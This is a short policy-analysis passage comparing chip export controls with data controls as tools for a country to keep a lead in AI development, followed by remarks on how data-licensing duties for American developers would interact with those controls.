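Chips are also much easier to control than data. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips fills a large building and needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity. Few companies make such chips, so a government can restrict them at the source, but it can't recall a dataset once someone has copied it abroad.

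Chip controls are therefore the better tool for maintaining a lead over a foreign rival, and in the race model a larger lead allows the leader to take more precautions. They don't reduce rivalry among domestic developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their chips. They may also increase enmity between the countries, which would cancel part of the benefit.

If a government tightened chip controls and licensing duties at the same time, the licensing duties would reduce the lead that the chip controls protect. It could avoid most of that loss by choosing a revenue-based licence with immediate access to the works, which would cost American developers money but wouldn't delay their training.
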